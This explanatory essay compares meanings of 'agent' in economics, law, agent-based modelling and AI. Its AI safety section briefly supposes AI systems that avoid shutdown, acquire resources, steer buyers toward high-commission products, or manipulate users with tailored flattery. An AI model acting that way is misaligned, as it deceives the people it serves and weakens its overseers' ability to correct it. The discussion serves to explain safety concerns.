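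Economists move easily between the two main senses of "agent". Arrow contrasts the principal-agent relation with ordinary fixed-price dealings "among economic agents", and this is unlikely to confuse readers. Writers from other fields sometimes notice only one sense. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, write that economics, law and computer science commonly understand an agent as an entity that acts on behalf of another party. This leaves out consumers who shop for themselves, whom economists also call agents. The omission seems to have had little effect on the paper, because its experiments test how well language models perform in matching markets and don't depend on the history of the word.

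### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A simple case of hidden action shows how the principal-agent model works. Suppose a landowner hires a driller to look for water. Finding water is worth $100,000 to the owner. A careful survey raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, but takes effort that the driller counts as a $10,000 loss. The owner can see whether there is water but not whether the driller did the survey. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. The driller's next-best option is worth nothing. The driller also has no savings, so pay can't fall below zero.

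If the owner could see the survey, the owner would pay 10 for it and expect a profit of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. With no survey and no pay, the owner would expect 0.4 × 100 = 40. The survey is worth doing because it adds 40 in expected value and costs 10.

But when the survey is hidden, a fixed fee of 10 doesn't work, because the driller gets it either way and will skip the survey. The owner needs to reward success. Let b be a bonus that the owner pays only if there is water. The bonus has to satisfy two conditions.

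The driller must do at least as well by making the effort as by skipping it. Economists call this incentive compatibility:

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so 0.4b ≥ 10, and b ≥ 25

The driller must also do at least as well by taking the job as by turning it down. This is the participation constraint:

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0, so b ≥ 12.5

The smallest bonus that meets both conditions is 25. At 25 the driller is indifferent between working and shirking, and economists usually assume that the agent then does what the principal wants. A bonus of 25.01 would make the driller prefer to work. The driller expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20, which leaves a surplus of 10 after the cost of effort. The owner expects 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60.

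| Contract | Does the driller survey? | Driller's surplus | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | No | 0 | 40 |
| Bonus of 12.5 | No | 5 | 35 |
| Bonus of 25 | Yes | 10 | 60 |
| Owner can see the survey and pays 10 for it | Yes | 0 | 70 |

The bonus of 12.5 is worse for the owner than no bonus. It would cover the driller's effort, but the driller can expect 5 for doing nothing and so prefers to do nothing. Also paying for failure wouldn't help, because the owner would have to raise the reward for success by the same amount to keep the gap at 25.

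The table's last row also shows that a conflict of interest isn't enough to cause a problem. The driller dislikes effort there too, but the owner can pay for it directly. LaCroix (2026) makes the same point in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, which extends the framework to AI systems. LaCroix adds that a conflict isn't necessary either, since an agent that shares the principal's interests may act wrongly when information is missing.

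The driller earns a surplus only because the owner can't charge for failure. If the driller had savings, the owner could pay 15 for success and demand 10 for failure. The gap would still be 25, but the driller's expected pay would be 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10, just enough to cover the effort, and the owner would make 70. Alternatively, the driller could pay the owner 70 up front and keep the full 100 if there was water. Arrow describes this kind of solution, in which the agent bears all the risk, and notes that it breaks down once the possible losses are more than the agent could afford, as they are for the chief executive of a big company.

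A limit on the driller's losses can also prevent useful work. If water were worth only 40, the survey would still be worthwhile, adding 0.4 × 40 = 16 in expected value for a cost of 10. But the owner would make 0.8 × 40 − 20 = 12 with the bonus and 0.4 × 40 = 16 without it, and so would rather have no survey.

### The general model and the cost of risk

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, writes the general problem in the same way. The agent chooses an effort level e, which costs c(e) and affects the outcome x. The principal picks a payment rule s(x) and the effort level it should bring about, to maximize E[x − s(x) | e], the outcome that the principal can expect to keep. Two conditions apply:

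- **Incentive compatibility:** E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), for every other effort level e′
- **Participation:** E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U, where U is the utility that the agent could get elsewhere

Arrow preferred the term "participation condition" to economists' older name for it, "individual rationality", which he thought was easy to misinterpret. Holmström uses "effort" somewhat loosely, to mean whatever a lawyer, doctor or chief executive does that is a burden to them and useful to the person they serve.

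The trouble in the driller's case came from a lack of savings. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) concentrates on a different cause, most people's dislike of risk. A bonus motivates the agent but also makes the agent's income depend on luck, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

In one of the paper's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe effort, the best contract would pay a fixed ¼ and require an effort of 1. When the owner sees only the running time x, the best contract pays ¼(x + ½)², and the repairman's effort falls to ½, which halves the average running time. Both contracts are calculated with the same weight on the repairman's welfare. The owner could induce more effort with steeper rewards, but the harm to the repairman from the extra risk would outweigh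 the benefit of the extra running time.

The best contract in such models rewards outcomes that are evidence of effort. In the driller's case, success is twice as likely with a survey as without one, and failure is three times as likely without one. Holmström found it surprising that the payments are set as if the principal were inferring effort from the outcome, because the principal in the model has designed the contract and already knows what the agent will choose.

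A contract should therefore use an extra piece of information if and only if it reveals something about the agent's action that the outcome alone does not. For example, a good lock may prevent a burglary but not affect how much a burglar takes. In that case, an insurer should make the customer pay a fixed amount if a burglary happens and cover the rest of the loss, because the insurer can learn nothing more about the lock from the size of the loss.

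### Agency in law

Lawyers use the word "agent" mainly to settle when one person's acts bind another. The standard definition in the United States comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. Agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first.

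The agent can also change the principal's legal position. If a collector authorizes a dealer to buy a painting in the collector's name, and the dealer signs the contract, the collector owes the seller the price. Desai and Riedl (2026) stress in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency therefore usually involves three parties, and that much of the law exists to protect the third party.

A principal can't spell out every step, so an agent's authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. It must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, but the boss doesn't say how to send it. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because the choice is reasonable given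 the urgency and lack of instructions.

Agents owe the principal several duties, including loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Care requires them to be as competent and diligent as agents normally are in similar circumstances, or more so if they have special skills. An agent who breaks these duties may have to return money and sometimes pay punitive damages, and the principal can end the relationship.

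### What each definition leaves out

The economic model has something like consent, since the agent must be willing to take the job. But the participation constraint only requires the job to be at least as good for the agent as the other options. The agent doesn't have to agree to serve the principal's interests or follow the principal's instructions, and in Arrow's case of the careless driver there is no agreement at all. Even the driller in the worked example might not be an agent in law. If the owner had no right to direct the work and the driller made no contracts in the owner's name, a court would probably treat the driller as only a contractor.

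The model also leaves out duty. If the owner offers a bonus of 20, the driller skips the survey, and an economist will say that the bonus was too small. A legal agent who had agreed to do the survey would be in breach of duty, whatever the bonus. An economist could add the threat of a lawsuit to the payments, but the driller in the model would then do the survey only to avoid a loss, whereas some people do their duty even when nobody could catch them neglecting it.

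Arrow recognized that this omission limits what the theory can explain. A patient can't monitor a doctor's effort, so the theory implies that fees should depend on how well the patient does. In practice they don't, and Arrow suggests that professional ethics, formal punishment and reputation do much to motivate doctors instead. This limitation comes from what the model assumes about people, not from confusion over "agent".

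The law doesn't require an agent to optimize. The legal tests refer to reasonable beliefs and normal diligence, and an agent can meet them without finding the best option. An economist would ask why the assistant didn't use the $75 service, if it would have arrived in time, while a court would need to know only whether the $150 choice was reasonable. The legal definition doesn't specify what agents want or predict what they will do, so it can't be used to work out that a bonus should be 25.

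The three definitions can therefore classify the same person differently:

| | Economic agent? | Agent in a principal-agent model? | Agent in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buying their own dinner | Yes | No | No |
| A driver who injures a stranger | Yes | Yes, in Arrow's broad sense | No |
| An assistant sending the boss's document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A corporate executive | Yes | Yes, with the shareholders as principal | Yes, usually with the corporation as principal |

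The executive is the case most likely to cause a real mistake, because executives count as agents in every column but their principal changes. Jensen and Meckling call the relationship between shareholders and managers a "pure agency relationship". Their economic model of incentives can't establish that executives owe shareholders a legal duty of loyalty, though corporate law may impose one for other reasons. Inferring that duty from the legal rule that agents owe loyalty to their principals would confuse the two meanings of "agent". Jensen and Meckling define their term and mention separately the relationships that people "normally" classify as agency, such as those in real estate, so a careful reader can tell that they are using the word in a special sense.

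## "Agent" in agent-based models: one unit of a simulated population

An agent in an agent-based model is one member of a simulated population, and may represent a person, a household, a trader or a bird. Unlike economic agents, these agents don't need consistent preferences. Researchers build these models to find out what pattern a population produces when each member follows a given rule.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) explains the idea with a flock of starlings. The flock moves like a single organism, but it has no leader, and each bird responds only to its neighbors. In the 1980s, programmers found that simulating the birds individually reproduced the movement of the flock without anyone programming it.

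### Segregation on a street of eight houses

Thomas Schelling's models of segregation, from the early 1970s, are the classic example. A small version has eight households on one street, four of type X and four of type O. A household is content if at least half of its next-door neighbors are of its own type, so one neighbor of each type is acceptable. At each turn, the leftmost discontented household moves to the nearest gap where it would be content, and the others shift along to make room.

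| Move | Street afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | X O X O X O X O |
| The X at the left end moves past one house | O X X O X O X O |
| The O now at the left end moves past two | X X O O X O X O |
| The third X from the left moves past one | X X O O O X X O |
| The O at the right end moves past two | X X O O O O X X |

After four moves everyone is content and the street stops changing. At the start, none of the seven pairs of next-door neighbors were the same type, and now five are. On average, 75% of a household's neighbors are like itself, although no household required more than half. The arrangement X X O O X X O O would also have satisfied everyone and been more mixed, but no household considers the street as a whole.

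These households don't learn, because they follow the same rule on every turn. They don't optimize either. A household takes the nearest acceptable place without looking for the best one, and it is no more satisfied with two neighbors of its own type than with one.

The example shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any real city, because, as Larooij and Törnberg point out, several different rules can produce the same large-scale pattern. They also complain that Schelling's model seems to trace segregation to an innate mutual dislike and ignores structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of mortgages in certain neighborhoods). "Dislike" is too strong for households that are content with one neighbor of each type. But the complaint about omissions is fair, since the model lets every household move wherever it likes, which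 a family that can't get a mortgage is unable to do.

### Growing an explanation

In Sugarscape, from Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*, agents live on a grid where sugar grows unevenly. They differ in eyesight and appetite. Each agent moves to the richest free spot it can see, collects the sugar there, uses some up, and dies if it runs out. These agents optimize, though short-sightedly, so agents in agent-based models can resemble economic agents more than Schelling's households do. After many turns, a few agents hold much of the sugar. *SocioVerse2* (2026) treats this growth of inequality, along with Schelling's segregation, as a standard demonstration that simple local rules can produce collective patterns.

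Epstein later argued that explaining how a pattern emerges requires growing it from the behavior of individuals. Growing it isn't enough, though, because other rules might produce the same pattern. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) therefore proposes intervening on the suspected mechanism and measuring the effect. In Sugarscape, for example, a researcher could give every agent the same eyesight and see how much of the inequality remains.

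### Traders with zero intelligence

In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and they trade when a bid meets an ask. When people trade this way in a laboratory, prices and quantities quickly approach the levels that supply and demand predict, even though nobody knows anyone else's costs or values. Economists had usually attributed this to traders' efforts to maximize their gains. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested that explanation by replacing people with programs that named prices at random.

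Six programs were buyers and six were sellers. Each buyer had a value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a cost for every unit it could sell. The unconstrained programs picked prices at random from 1 to 200. The constrained programs also picked at random, but a buyer never bid above its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost. Neither kind remembered or learned anything. Gode and Sunder compared both kinds with business students in five markets that differed in supply and demand (Ladley, 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*).

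They measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. If a buyer who values a unit at 100 gets it from a seller whose cost is 60, the pair gains 40 in total, whatever the price. If the buyer values it at 50, the pair loses 10.

According to a review by Duffy, average efficiency was 78.3% with the unconstrained programs, 98.7% with the constrained programs, and 97.6% with people. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) lists the unconstrained programs' efficiency in the five markets as 90.0%, 90.0%, 76.7%, 48.8%, and 86.0%.

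The constraint helps because it rules out every trade that loses money, and it also affects who trades first. A buyer with a high value draws its bids from a wider range than a buyer with a low value, so it tends to bid more and trade sooner. Low-cost sellers have a similar advantage. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022), Sunder recalls that the two of them were convinced a software bug had caused the result. They spent months looking and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

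Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a "budget constraint" and credited the high efficiency largely to the structure of the market, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat object that the rule instead describes how the traders behave, since they refuse any trade that would leave them worse off. An ordinary budget constraint wouldn't stop a rich buyer from paying $100 for something worth $50 to them, and the organizers of a real market couldn't enforce the no-loss rule because they don't know what the goods are worth to each buyer.

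The term "budget constraint" may have done real damage here. The constraint that raised efficiency in the experiment was a ban on losses, so it doesn't follow that the ordinary budget constraints markets impose would have the same effect. Gjerstad and Shachat quote several prominent economists who repeated the result in terms of budget constraints, and they blame the misreading for years of unproductive debate. Sunder replies, in effect, that the no-loss rule is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints in markets. That is reasonable for a laboratory buyer who can spend only what the experimenter will pay for the unit, but not for most buyers elsewhere.

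Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converge in these simulations. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 with the constrained programs and 1.70 with people. The programs' prices tend to settle toward the end of each period, but they swing as widely as before when the next period starts.

Other critics tested the programs in different markets. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the programs' average price can be far from the predicted price when supply and demand are asymmetric. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* (Miller, 2002) added a second season with higher demand and let buyers stock up for it during the first. The programs stocked up too much, so prices rose too high in the first season and crashed in the second. Their efficiency averaged 87.7% over 2,000 runs, while people in the original experiment had reached at least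 95% in every period after the first.

Gode and Sunder's result also depends on cancelling all outstanding offers after each trade and having the programs draw new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes these new draws and finds that refusing losses is then no longer enough to make a double auction efficient. But the double auction still does better than other procedures that handle trades one at a time, which gives some support to the idea that a market's rules matter.

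The experiment shows that a simple market can reach nearly full efficiency without traders who plan, learn or maximize. How traders behave still matters, since the no-loss rule accounts for the difference between 78.3% and 98.7% efficiency. Sunder describes the efficiency as a kind of intelligence embedded in the market's rules, so "intelligence" here means a property of the whole system that no individual trader has.

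### Studying a system or doing a job

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, used a model with randomly placed orders to study data from the London Stock Exchange. A random trader is useful in an agent-based model because its lack of skill helps researchers separate the effects of the market's rules from those of the traders' strategies.

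A multi-agent system, by contrast, is built to perform a task, and its designers judge it by how well it does so. *MALBO* (Sabbatella, 2025) describes a team of AI programs for research tasks, in which a manager directs other programs that search the web, examine images and read files. Sabbatella looked for the best language model for each role, scoring teams on accuracy and cost. Some teams that mixed models cost up to 65.8% less than teams that used one model throughout, with no loss of performance. These results don't depend on whether the team behaves like a human office, which would be the main question for an agent-based model of one.

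The same code can serve both purposes. An engineer might simulate a fleet of delivery robots to see where they get stuck, then install the programs in real robots. The abbreviation "MAS" is also ambiguous, because Hoshino and colleagues use it for "multi-agent simulation" while many computer scientists use it for "multi-agent system". Larooij and Törnberg avoid the problem by stating that their review covers only studies that model human behavior and excludes those that focus on completing a task.

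### Two kinds of heterogeneous agent model

Economists also use "heterogeneous agent model" for two kinds of work. Both replace the single representative agent of traditional macroeconomics, but with different things.

In macroeconomics, the agents are usually households that optimize. In a 1998 model by Krusell and Smith, households face a risk of unemployment that they can't fully insure against, and each decides how much to save to maximize its expected lifetime utility. They end up with different amounts of wealth, partly because some have been luckier than others. An, Chang and Kim were working in this tradition when they compared a model economy of varied households with a representative agent.

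In finance, the agents are often traders who follow simple rules. "Fundamentalists" expect prices to return to what an asset is really worth, while "chartists" look for patterns in past prices. In a model Brock and Hommes published in the same year, traders switch between forecasting rules according to how well each has recently performed, which can make prices fluctuate chaotically.

The difference matters for predictions. If the government changes unemployment benefits, a Krusell-Smith household works out a new savings plan, whereas a rule-following trader responds only if the change affects something in its rules. A reader who applied a conclusion from one literature to the other could therefore make a mistake. But the risk seems small, because the surrounding discussion of household saving or asset prices usually makes clear which kind of model an economist means.

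### Populations of language models

Agent-based modeling declined in the social sciences after 2010. Larooij and Törnberg report that critics found the agents too simple to represent people and the models too loosely connected to data. Researchers could almost never replicate the models, and some published findings turned out to result from software bugs. Theorists had also described the agents as intelligent, adaptive and goal-seeking, though most agents followed a series of "if-then" rules.

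Language models could fix the problem of simplicity. Instead of writing a rule, the researcher gives a language model a description of a person, a memory and some way to plan, and asks it what that person would do. In a 2023 study by Park and colleagues, 25 characters simulated this way lived in a virtual town called Smallville. Hoshino and colleagues write that the characters began to cooperate in ways nobody had programmed. In EconAgent, a later simulation of an economy, the characters read about inflation and interest rates before deciding how much to work and spend. Other platforms now simulate thousands or millions of characters.

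It is harder to show that the agents behave like the people they represent. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, some of which had more than one main method of validation. A main method in 14 studies was non-quantitative comparison with well-known social patterns. In 12, it was the judgment of people or other language models, often about whether the behavior was believable, and in 12 it was comparison with human data. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) likewise argues that plausible interaction isn't enough, and that researchers need evidence that the agents, mechanisms and overall outcomes all match what they are studying.

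Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make validation harder. Anyone can read the rule for a Schelling household, but nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters why it decided to move. Language models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. A model trained on text about Schelling's work might produce a segregated street because the setup matches that text, in which case the simulation would reveal little about how segregation arises. *SocioVerse2* proposes to rerun Schelling's model and Sugarscape with language models making the decisions, which is a useful check on whether they reproduce known results but can't rule out that those results come from their training data.

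Results from 2026 are mixed and depend on what researchers compare. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that the main effects in one set of simulations closely matched those in an experiment with 120 people (correlation 0.915). *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) studied cooperation in networks where each participant can benefit from others' cooperation without contributing. Its language model reproduced the overall level of cooperation and how it changed over time, but not how varied people's strategies were or how people adjusted to what others did.

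How much this failure matters depends on the research question. A researcher who only wants to predict the total amount of cooperation may not need accurate individuals, just as Gode and Sunder didn't need realistic traders. But a policy that changes how particular people respond, such as a reward for those who rarely cooperate, could affect real people differently from the simulated ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a related criticism, that language models tend to converge toward an "average persona", and describes methods for validating these simulations as still at an early stage.

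### A model of a person or a software worker?

*AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* (2026) limits its argument to language models that researchers explicitly use as proxies for individual people. This limit is necessary because the same software can also do tasks on someone's behalf, and the two uses require different tests.

Hoshino and colleagues' experiment shows how much the tests can differ. They put language models into matching markets, in which participants rank their options and a central procedure assigns places, as in school admissions. Under some procedures nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but people in experiments sometimes do it anyway because they misunderstand or distrust the rules. In comparable settings, the language models reported truthfully much more often than people did.

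Hoshino and colleagues are studying a market in which people delegate the task to AI, so these models' truthful reports are a finding about how that market would work, and possibly good news for the parents. If the models were standing in for parents, the simulation would be wrong, and a school district that relied on it would underestimate how often parents misreport.

The paper connects the two roles more closely than this result suggests. It endorses the view that before people can delegate important decisions to a language model, the model must faithfully reflect human behavior and be consistent with the individual's preferences. Consistency with preferences is a sensible condition, but it is doubtful that the model must also reflect human behavior. A parent who would have ranked the schools badly because the rules were confusing wants an assistant that acts on their preferences, not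 one that repeats their mistake. Evidence that a language model imitates people well therefore doesn't show that it would serve them well, and a good assistant may be a poor subject for a simulated experiment.

A single unit can be both a simulated agent and a software worker. To learn what will happen when AI assistants negotiate with one another, researchers can build a simulation from the same language models the assistants use. The units then represent software instead of people, and the researchers need to check that the models, instructions and tools match those in actual use.

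## "Agent" in AI safety and in commercial AI: a system with goals, or a model that uses tools

AI safety researchers judge whether a system is an agent by whether it has goals, which they infer from how it would behave if the world were different. Companies that sell products built on large language models (LLMs) go by how developers built the software, particularly whether the model chooses its own steps and tools.

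### The intentional stance

The safety meaning draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player might predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance is to trace the electricity through its circuits. The design stance is to follow its program and assume that nothing breaks. For the best chess computers, both were already impractical in 1971, even for the designers. A player's best hope was the intentional stance, which is to suppose that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then to work out the most rational move.

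One can take this stance toward anything, as with Shoham's light switch. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagines a lectern that wants above all to stay where it is. He doesn't count it as a believer, because the stance lets us predict nothing that we didn't already know. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often lets us make predictions that we have no other practical way to make.

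Dennett argues that whether the intentional stance works is an objective fact, even though adopting it is a free choice. Agency still seems to depend on the observer's ignorance, since a good enough physicist would never need the stance. In reply, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict from physics alone exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order.

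In 1971 Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. By 1981 he held that all there is to having beliefs is being reliably predictable when treated as having them. Safety researchers need only the earlier, weaker position, because an AI system that reliably acts as if it wants money could empty a bank account whether or not it really wants anything.

### Tool AI and agent AI

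Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI doesn't need goals of its own. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but has no "utility" to maximize. It displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Karnofsky accepted that a highly general AI agent would be dangerous, but thought developers could get some of the benefits by building a tool instead.

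Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea of tool AI to 2011 and lists ways that a system could cause trouble just by answering questions, such as giving answers that manipulate users into asking easier ones. Gwern's broader objection, reflected in the title, is that tools tend to become agents. For example, a developer could connect a route planner to a car's steering without changing how the software plans routes.

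Karnofsky's contrast combines two properties, having a goal and acting without a person choosing each step, and these objections each concern a different one. The manipulative question-answerer has something like a goal, but can affect the world only through its users. The route planner in the car acts without waiting for a person, but may have no more of a goal than it had on a phone. Safety researchers' definitions of "agent" mostly concern goals, while commercial definitions mostly concern the ability to act independently.

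### A causal test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the safety meaning more exact by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

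0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30. The better choice changes if an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time:

| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
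| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do as well as a real one under the original conditions. When the conditions change, only the real mouse learns to go left.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They draw a causal diagram of the mouse's choice, position and reward. For each of these variables, they add another that represents the rule that governs it, such as the mouse's policy or the slipperiness of the ice. Experimenters then change the rules one at a time. If the policy responds to changes in the choice's consequences, the procedure classifies the choice as a decision and can identify the reward as its objective. The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, so experimenters would learn nothing about its goals by moving the cheese once without warning.

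A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, but the training process that produced it is. Many reinforcement learning researchers would call the policy itself an agent.

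An LLM is a harder case. Even after its developers have stopped training it, it may choose another button if a user tells it that the "save" button now deletes files. It would then be changing its policy in response to new consequences, so an LLM could pass the test without its training process.

### Why safety researchers care about adaptation

Suppose a shopping assistant keeps recommending shoes that pay a high commission. If it is following a fixed list, deleting those shoes from the list solves the problem. If it has the goal of earning commissions, it may find another product that pays as much, or another way to send buyers to the same shop. Its developers would have to change that goal or anticipate every way it might pursue it.

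Kenton and colleagues give two more general reasons for concern. An agent pursuing a goal can cause harm in situations that its designers didn't anticipate. And some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for many final goals, so an agent might pursue them even though nobody asked it to. They also warn that researchers can get a safety analysis wrong by misidentifying the agent. For example, someone who examined only a trained policy could overlook that the process that trained it was goal-directed.

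Mice pass the test, so passing it doesn't make a system dangerous. Kenton and colleagues note that other researchers have in mind a much stronger kind of agent, with self-awareness, planning and large-scale goals. The definition also doesn't imply that capable AI systems will become agents. Some writers base that claim on coherence theorems, which are mathematical results about consistent choice.

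### What companies call an agent

Three companies that help developers build LLM agents have published definitions:

| Company | What makes a system an agent | What doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model directs its own process and use of tools | "Workflows", in which code written in advance sets the path |
| OpenAI | The model manages a task and chooses tools, working independently on the user's behalf | Simple chatbots, models that reply once, sentiment classifiers |
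| LangChain | The model decides the application's control flow, meaning which step runs next | Programs in which the model only produces text within a fixed sequence |

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* adds that agents are typically just LLMs using tools in a loop. The model takes an action, such as running code, reads the result, and decides what to do next until it finishes or reaches a limit. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes much the same loop.

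The definitions differ on simpler systems. Suppose a model reads each customer's message and sends it to either the refunds department or technical support. Anthropic classifies this kind of routing as a workflow, not an agent. LangChain's *What is an agent?* says that a model choosing between two paths meets its definition but isn't what most people expect of an agent. OpenAI's guide has a similar example, in which a "triage agent" passes customers' questions to other agents for sales, orders or repairs.

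A developer who moves from one company's documentation to another's could therefore misunderstand a statement about agents. The risk is small for anyone who reads the definitions, which all three companies state near the top. In a blog post also called *Building effective agents*, Willison praises Anthropic for stating its definition early and complains that most people who talk about agents assume everyone shares theirs.

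Of the three definitions, only OpenAI's requires acting on someone's behalf. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) uses almost the same words, so this seems to be settled usage at the company. The requirement brings the product closer to an agent in law, although software can do a task for a user without owing the user any duty. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* also mentions achieving a goal. The goal there is most naturally read as the task the user assigns, and the definition doesn't require the system to have any aim that outlasts the task.

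"Tool" has also changed meaning. Karnofsky used it for the alternative to an agent, but in the companies' documents a tool is something an agent uses, such as a search engine or database. OpenAI points out that one agent can also serve as a tool for another.

### Tools without goals, and goals without tools

The customer-service router can be an agent in LangChain's sense without having a stable goal. Suppose it can also look up a customer's order before deciding where to send the message, so it uses a tool. Now suppose the refunds department starts deleting every message it receives. A router that only matches messages to topics will keep sending messages about refunds there, because "Refunds" is still the correct label. It isn't trying to get the customer a refund, and it fails Kenton and colleagues' test for that goal.

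Dennett's chess computer counts as an agent in the AI safety sense, but not under any of the three companies' definitions. The best way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to win. A program that searches for winning moves would choose different ones if a programmer changed how bishops move and updated its copy of the rules. But the chess computer isn't a language model, and it can't search the web, send an email or do anything except play chess.

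A chatbot without tools could be a more worrying case of the same kind. If training had led it to seek users' approval, it might learn which flattery works on each person and change its approach when the flattery stopped working. OpenAI's guide excludes simple chatbots from its definition of an agent, which is sensible in a guide to building software, but a system without tools could still have goals worth worrying about.

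Many current products fit both meanings, at least during a task. When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent reads the error and often tries a different method. "It is trying to make the test pass" explains this behavior well. The goal may disappear when the task ends. Safety researchers care a great deal about how long a goal lasts and whether the same goals reappear across tasks, but the commercial definitions don't depend on either.

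### Degrees of agency

Some researchers avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else. Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic. Bent groups their account with several others that treat agency as a spectrum with more than one dimension. Applied roughly to the examples above, the four characteristics give these results:

| Characteristic | Message router | Chess computer | Coding agent |
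|---|---|---|---|
| Works out for itself how to do the task | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Affects the world without a person in between | Somewhat | Only on the board | Yes, if it can run code |
| Acts as if pursuing an objective | Very little | Strongly | Strongly, during a task |
| Plans over a long period | No | Within a game | Within a task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use a different set of dimensions, chosen with governance in mind: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The chess computer would score low on generality however well it played, whereas the coding agent might score fairly high. A regulator could use such a profile to match rules to particular risks, for instance by requiring a person's approval only for systems that can directly do a lot of damage.

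LangChain's scale, described in Ou's *What is an AI agent?* (2026), measures only whether the model or the programmer decides the output of each step, which step comes next, and what steps are available. A router is in the middle of its six levels, and Voyager, a program that learned skills in the game Minecraft and stored them for later use, is at the top. Ou compares the scale to the numbered levels of driving automation, which let engineers discuss a car without arguing about whether it is "really" self-driving.

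The comparison is fair for engineers, who need to know how much testing and monitoring a system requires, but a system's position on LangChain's scale doesn't show whether it has a goal. Combining the dimensions of the broader accounts into one score can also mislead, because a chess computer and a router could get similar totals for opposite reasons. A rule that applies only to "agents" still needs a cutoff. Bent's proposal combines a spectrum with minimum requirements, which would at least make the cutoff explicit.

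### "Agentic" as obedient and as self-directed

The adjective "agentic" has had two nearly opposite meanings in psychology. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks, and many obeyed. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram explained this by an "agentic state", which he contrasted with autonomy. People in this state see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do.

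Albert Bandura, another psychologist, used "agentic" to describe people who direct themselves by forming intentions, making decisions and exercising control over their lives. Botti traces the word to psychologists in the 1970s, naming Goffman and Fiske, and credits Bandura with introducing it "in the context of human agency" in 1986. This account leaves out Milgram, whose book, also about human behavior, came out twelve years before Bandura's. Bandura may have popularized the self-directed meaning, but he wasn't the first psychologist to call people agentic.

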